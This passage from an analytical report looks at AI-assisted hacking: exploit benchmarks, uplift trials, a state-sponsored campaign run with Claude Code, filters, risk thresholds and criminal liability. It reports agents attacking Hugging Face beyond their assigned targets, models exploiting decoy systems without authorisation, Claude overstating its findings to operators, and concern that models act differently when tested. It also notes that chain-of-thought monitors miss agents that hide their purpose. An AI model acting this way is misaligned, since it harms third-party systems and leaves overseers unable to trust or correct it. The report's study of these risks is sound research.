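Being able to find a flaw doesn't always mean being able to exploit it, or the reverse. Fang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that finding a flaw was harder than exploiting it, but they worked mainly with fairly simple web applications. On well-defended software, exploiting a flaw can be harder. Claude Opus 4.6 found many flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment, though the test left out some of the browser's normal defences.

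ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, measures how well models do this second task. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. According to *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 patched flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Cheng and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The models had two hours per task, with some common defences switched off.

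Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it didn't use the intended flaw. The test doesn't count these as successes. They are interesting for the dispute about planning because the task description had pointed the model towards a different attack. The model didn't necessarily discover new flaws, though, since old versions of popular software often contain other flaws that people have already described.

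All the intended flaws are public too, so a model may have read about some of the exploits. In at least one case, there is some evidence that it had not. ExploitBench is a test based on 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of them. For one of the 21, Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test, recognised the model's approach as one he had discussed privately with the person who wrote an earlier exploit. The two had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he knew of no public information about the technique.

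In this case the model took an apparently new route from an old flaw to control of the program. This is harder for the recombination view to explain than many new flaws of a familiar kind would be, because the model seems to have put together a sequence that two experts had considered and rejected. But it is a single example, chosen because it was striking, and the individual techniques may well have been in the training data.

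In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan describes an experiment that started from a flaw in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. The flaw had no public exploit. Two agents worked out how to use it to read and change the program's memory, and they solved most of the challenges he set in less than an hour. He says they did this by reading source code, debugging, and trial and error. A sceptic could still point to the trial and error, but the agents couldn't have copied an exploit that nobody had published.

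### Human attackers reuse techniques too

Carlini and colleagues point out that most people who find and exploit flaws reuse known classes. They are answering the objection that real planning would produce new kinds of attack, so a model that reuses familiar ones is only recombining. The attackers who broke into Microsoft in 2021 used a class that had been public for ten years, and that is little reason to think they had no plan.

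Attackers often don't need a new flaw. Fang and colleagues point out that many organisations delay installing security patches, which leaves them open to publicly known attacks. An intruder who uses a published exploit still has to find out which machine is vulnerable and what she can reach from it. The tester's plan for the company's network has no original steps, but she had to work out which steps would get her into D.

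The comparison also applies to human attackers. A person who downloads an exploit and runs it against every address he can find hasn't devised an attack on any of them, even if he gets into a hundred. He may know less about his targets than a model that has read their code. Human hackers differ in how much they plan, so showing that a model behaves like one isn't enough to show that it is planning.

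Originality is a poor test of planning for the same reason. Inventing a new class of flaw is more impressive than planning, and very few security experts ever do it. The commercial attack planner described at the start devises its attacks without ever inventing a new class of flaw.

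## What the difference changes for misuse

The harm a hacking plan does to its victim depends on whether the steps work. If an intruder uses the plan to copy a company's customer database, the company loses the same records whether a model worked out the route through A or happened to assemble it from old reports. A model's ability to devise plans matters more for how many people can carry out an attack, and therefore for safeguards. Responsibility depends mostly on who adopted the plan.

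### When a person does the checking

The hypothetical imitator from the start of this report writes the plan that goes through A in 10 of every 100 drafts and the direct plan in the other 90. An expert who knows that D refuses the key from W can ask for twenty drafts and discard the direct plans. If the drafts are independent, there is about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one works, and she can find it without touching the network.

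A novice who can't tell the drafts apart has to try them. If each draft has a 10% chance of working and the company locks him out after three failed attempts, his chance of getting in is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The expert gets more working plans out of the model but needs it less, because someone who can spot the flaw in the direct plan could probably have found the route through A without the model. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means they already have.

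Trusting a model's answers without checking them can waste time, as an early experiment showed. In June 2023 four people spent a week on online hacking games for DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, which the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published in 2024. Three of them had no coding experience. They used either Google Search or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT supplied simple commands well. But when a task involved undoing a series of encryption steps, it put the steps in the wrong order and made up results for code it hadn't run. One of its answers had 25 of 30 characters right, including the first and last, so the mistake was easy to miss. A participant who trusted a wrong answer lost more than an hour and described ChatGPT's approachable manner as "false comfort".

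The experiment had four participants and used a model that is now very old, so it is weak evidence about current uplift. It does illustrate Kambhampati's claim that a model's plausible output is of limited use to someone who can't verify it.

### From chatbots to agents

A much larger trial also found little uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research organisation RAND ran for AISI from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND gave 157 people three practice attacks, each with several stages. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model.

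Access to a model raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every stage. This fits the idea that models supply general knowledge and people must assemble it into a working plan. But the evidence is limited, and the novices' gain could be due to chance.

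A few months later, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given up to eight hours. The prompts to the agent contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung.

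No novices took part in this second study, despite its title. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. The inference is reasonable for targets like these, which had no active defenders. In one case, a model saved time by building on progress that a different model had left on the target.

The models were newer than those in the trial and worked as agents instead of chatbots, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Working as an agent matters for novices because the agent gets feedback on whether a step has worked, so its user no longer has to judge the plan. On a target without alarms, the agent doesn't need to have devised the plan in advance, because trial and error could also get the novice in.

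People can even make an agent less effective. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 players at a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 newly written challenges. As time pressure grew, many teams handed whole challenges to an AI assistant. Experts gave it detailed technical context, while less experienced players often repeated vague requests, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues also ran 12 combinations of agents and Claude models on the same challenges. The best combination came second overall and cost $96.32 in fees. The researchers conclude that poor prompts and missing context often limited the human teams more than the model's reasoning did.

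Another comparison found that AI helped experienced teams but that less skilled teams did worse with it. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 contest teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The company did not assign teams at random, so the less skilled teams that used agents may already have been weaker than those that didn't. RAND instead estimates larger gains for novices. So it is uncertain whether novices or experts gain more from working with a model themselves. There is better evidence that, on undefended practice targets, the user's skill matters less when an agent does the whole job.

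### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of misuse involved professionals. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

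Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People made the main decisions.

| Stage | What people did | What Claude did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing targets | Chose them | Very little |
| Exploring networks | Gave the instruction to start | Mapped systems and looked for weaknesses |
| Breaking in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack | Developed and tested an attack, then used it |
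| Moving further in | Authorised the use of stolen login details | Tested which details worked on which systems |
| Taking data | Approved what to take | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

These figures measure Claude's share of the work, which isn't the same as its share of the planning. Claude systematically tested login details to find which systems they opened, and this takes little planning. The group had also built software that tracked the attack's state and moved the attack from one phase to the next, which is part of what the conventional planner does in CheckMate. This software may therefore have done some of the planning that Claude appeared to do.

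Claude also overstated its results, reporting login details that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but the group still got into some organisations' systems.

In its report, Anthropic names no victims and includes no logs that outsiders could use to check the estimates. It also uses the case to argue that defenders need models like Claude, which it sells. The reported division of labour between people and model is plausible, but the exact percentages are too poorly supported to rely on.

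### What a filter can judge

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they add filters that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. These safeguards act on the text and cannot detect how the model arrived at it. The direct plan and the plan through A would look almost identical to a filter. Only one of them works, but the filter would need D's rule to detect that, and the developer has no independent source for the rule.

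The text of a hacking plan doesn't reveal why the user wants it, since a security tester and a thief can ask for the same plan. DFRLab notes that material useful for hacking often closely resembles material for harmless purposes, and cites a study's observation that a phishing email and a marketing email may differ only in the sender's intention.

Critics can object that filters do more harm than good if many attack plans are plausible but faulty. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with an attack, of whom 990 are defenders and 10 are criminals. A filter that refuses 95% of the criminals and 5% of the defenders turns away about 10 criminals and 50 defenders. If only one plan in ten would have worked, the filter has kept about one working plan from a criminal while refusing about 50 people doing legitimate work.

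The numbers are invented, but refusals do hinder real defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 58 people on defensive tasks and found that a model's help led to fewer false alarms about phishing emails and fewer missed intrusions. Several players in the contest that Tang and colleagues studied said the assistant's refusals were the most frustrating part of using it. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with a model met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further messages to make progress. Aguirre and colleagues say this made them less efficient. Refusals presumably slow real attackers too, but they don't reliably stop persistent ones.

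The objection gets weaker as models improve. If nine plans in ten worked, the same filter would keep about eight or nine working plans from criminals. A faulty plan can also help an expert who can repair it, or an agent that can learn from the first failure. So the case for refusing depends on how often a model's help leads to a working attack, whether or not the model devised the plan.

A better answer to the defenders is to check who they are. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), organisations must prove their identity, accept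 limits on what they may do and pass a review of their security practices, while individual researchers need an invitation.

Vetting lets a developer give a security tester a hacking plan that it would refuse to a stranger. It probably works less well for a small charity whose only technician can't meet the vetting conditions and must use a public model that refuses more often. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for getting advanced AI to defenders before strong offensive capabilities become widely available, so it matters whether access extends to defenders like that technician.

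### Risk thresholds

Developers also must decide how strict each model's safeguards should be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases this on measured capability. It covers risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability levels for cybersecurity.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. In a later post, OpenAI also includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that recombines known plans could meet that description if a skilled group did the rest of the work.

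A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" against such targets when given only a high-level goal.

Testers can largely judge the second condition from results, even though the word "devise" seems to make it depend on what happens inside the model. The strategy has to be novel, so repeating a published attack isn't enough. The model gets only a goal, so no expert can have given it the plan. It also has to carry out the attack on a hardened target, where most faulty plans would fail. Block's giant lookup table could in principle pass such a test, and a developer would be right to restrict it, because it would be just as dangerous as a planner.

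The difference between recombining and devising still matters for interpreting the tests. Testers can try a model on only a small number of targets and must estimate how it would do on others. If it mostly recombines, good scores on familiar kinds of target will overstate what it can do on unfamiliar ones. GPT-6 Cyber's results vary a good deal between tests. Atom Heart Magazine reports that it solved each of the 11 scenarios in one outside evaluation at least once, but only 90 of 288 challenges in another, and none of the 15 hardest. OpenAI nevertheless rated it Critical.

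OpenAI had already taken precautions with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, before it was sure that the model met the definition. In August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. The pause was narrower than the 2025 framework's rule that the company must halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

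As one of the August precautions, monitors read Astra's chain of thought and interrupt risky activity. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. These monitors can catch an agent that writes about attacking something outside its task, as many of the July agents did, but an agent that doesn't write down its purpose would be harder to catch.

Thresholds for what a model can do don't measure what it will do without being asked. The 2025 framework treats long attacks "without being directed by a human" as a separate research category. For models at the High level, it also requires protection against both malicious users and misaligned models, meaning those that act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI has since measured how often models exploit decoy systems outside their assignment. Without explicit safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of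 cases, compared with 49.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Atom Heart Magazine. GPT-6 Cyber is the more capable attacker, so a model can be better at devising attacks but less likely to adopt unauthorised ones. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI still worries models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Supplying a plan and intending its use

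Criminal responsibility depends largely on what a person intended or knew. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes this explicit for people who provide or acquire the means of an attack. It covers any "article", including programs and electronic data, so a plan saved in a file would probably count as one.

| What the person does | What the person must intend or believe |
| --- | --- |
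| Makes, adapts, supplies or offers an article | Intends that someone will use it to commit a computer offence, or to help commit one |
| Supplies or offers an article | Believes that someone is likely to use it in that way |
| Obtains an article | Intends to use it in that way, or to pass it on for such use |

The tester who writes her page for the company commits none of these offences. A clerk who photographs the page and sells the file may commit one if he believes the buyer is likely to use it for a break-in, even though he neither devised nor adopted the plan and may not understand it. The section also doesn't require that the plan work, so the direct plan could be enough.

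The section is harder to apply to a company that offers a general-purpose model. The company surely knows that a few of its many users will commit crimes, but that is different from believing that a particular answer is likely to be used for one. It's also unclear who supplies a plan that a model writes on request, since nobody at the company has seen it and the model isn't a legal person. The user's position is simpler, because obtaining the plan in order to break in is itself an offence.

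The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has no equally general offence of supplying tools, but it does punish attempts and conspiracies. An attempt requires the intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, so having a plan on a computer usually wouldn't be enough. If a thief follows the direct plan and D rejects his key, he has attempted to get into D, and it's generally no defence that the plan was bound to fail. He has probably also committed a completed offence by entering W and taking the key.

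A conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. A lone user therefore can't conspire with a model, however fully it seems to go along with his plan, though two members of a group like GTG-1002 can still conspire with each other. Similarly, American federal courts hold that someone can't conspire with only an undercover government agent, because the agent doesn't really agree to the crime.

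A user who carries out a hack with a model is responsible for it even if the model intended nothing. Someone who tricks an innocent courier into carrying out a theft is still guilty of the theft, and American law expressly covers people who wilfully cause someone else to commit a criminal act. The operators of GTG-1002 chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so their guilt wouldn't depend on whether Claude had intentions or understood what it was doing.

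The user doesn't need to know the steps either. Under section 1 of the UK Act, a person's intention to gain unauthorised access needn't be directed at any particular computer or data. A user who tells an agent to steal the company's customer list has the required intention even if the agent devised the entire plan and the user has never heard of machine A.

### When no person asked for the attack

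The law is much less settled when an agent attacks a system that nobody told it to attack, as in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's staff had assigned practice targets. Section 1 requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised, and the American statute's main offences require intentional access. If no employee intended the agents to enter Hugging Face, it's hard to identify anyone who meets these conditions. The agents' text described the attack as out of scope, but that doesn't meet the conditions either, because the agents aren't legal persons.

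Recklessness offences cover only part of this gap. The UK Act punishes people who recklessly impair a computer's operation, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. The American offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional unauthorised access. Someone who runs a badly isolated experiment might be reckless in the ordinary sense without committing either offence.

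Cases between a clear instruction to hack and no such instruction are harder. A manager might tell an agent to get a competitor's prices "however you can" and take care not to ask how. If the agent hacks the competitor, a prosecutor could argue that the manager meant to include illegal means or deliberately avoided learning about them. The same hack would be much weaker evidence against him if he had asked only for prices from public websites.

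Victims could instead sue for compensation. The American statute allows some civil claims but excludes those for negligent design of software, so a victim might have to rely on ordinary negligence law. A court would then consider which precautions were reasonable and whether the developer should have foreseen the attack. Evidence that a model tends to adopt plans nobody gave it could matter a great deal here, even though the model can't be guilty. A developer whose own tests had shown a model attacking decoys in half the cases would struggle to argue that a real attack was unforeseeable.
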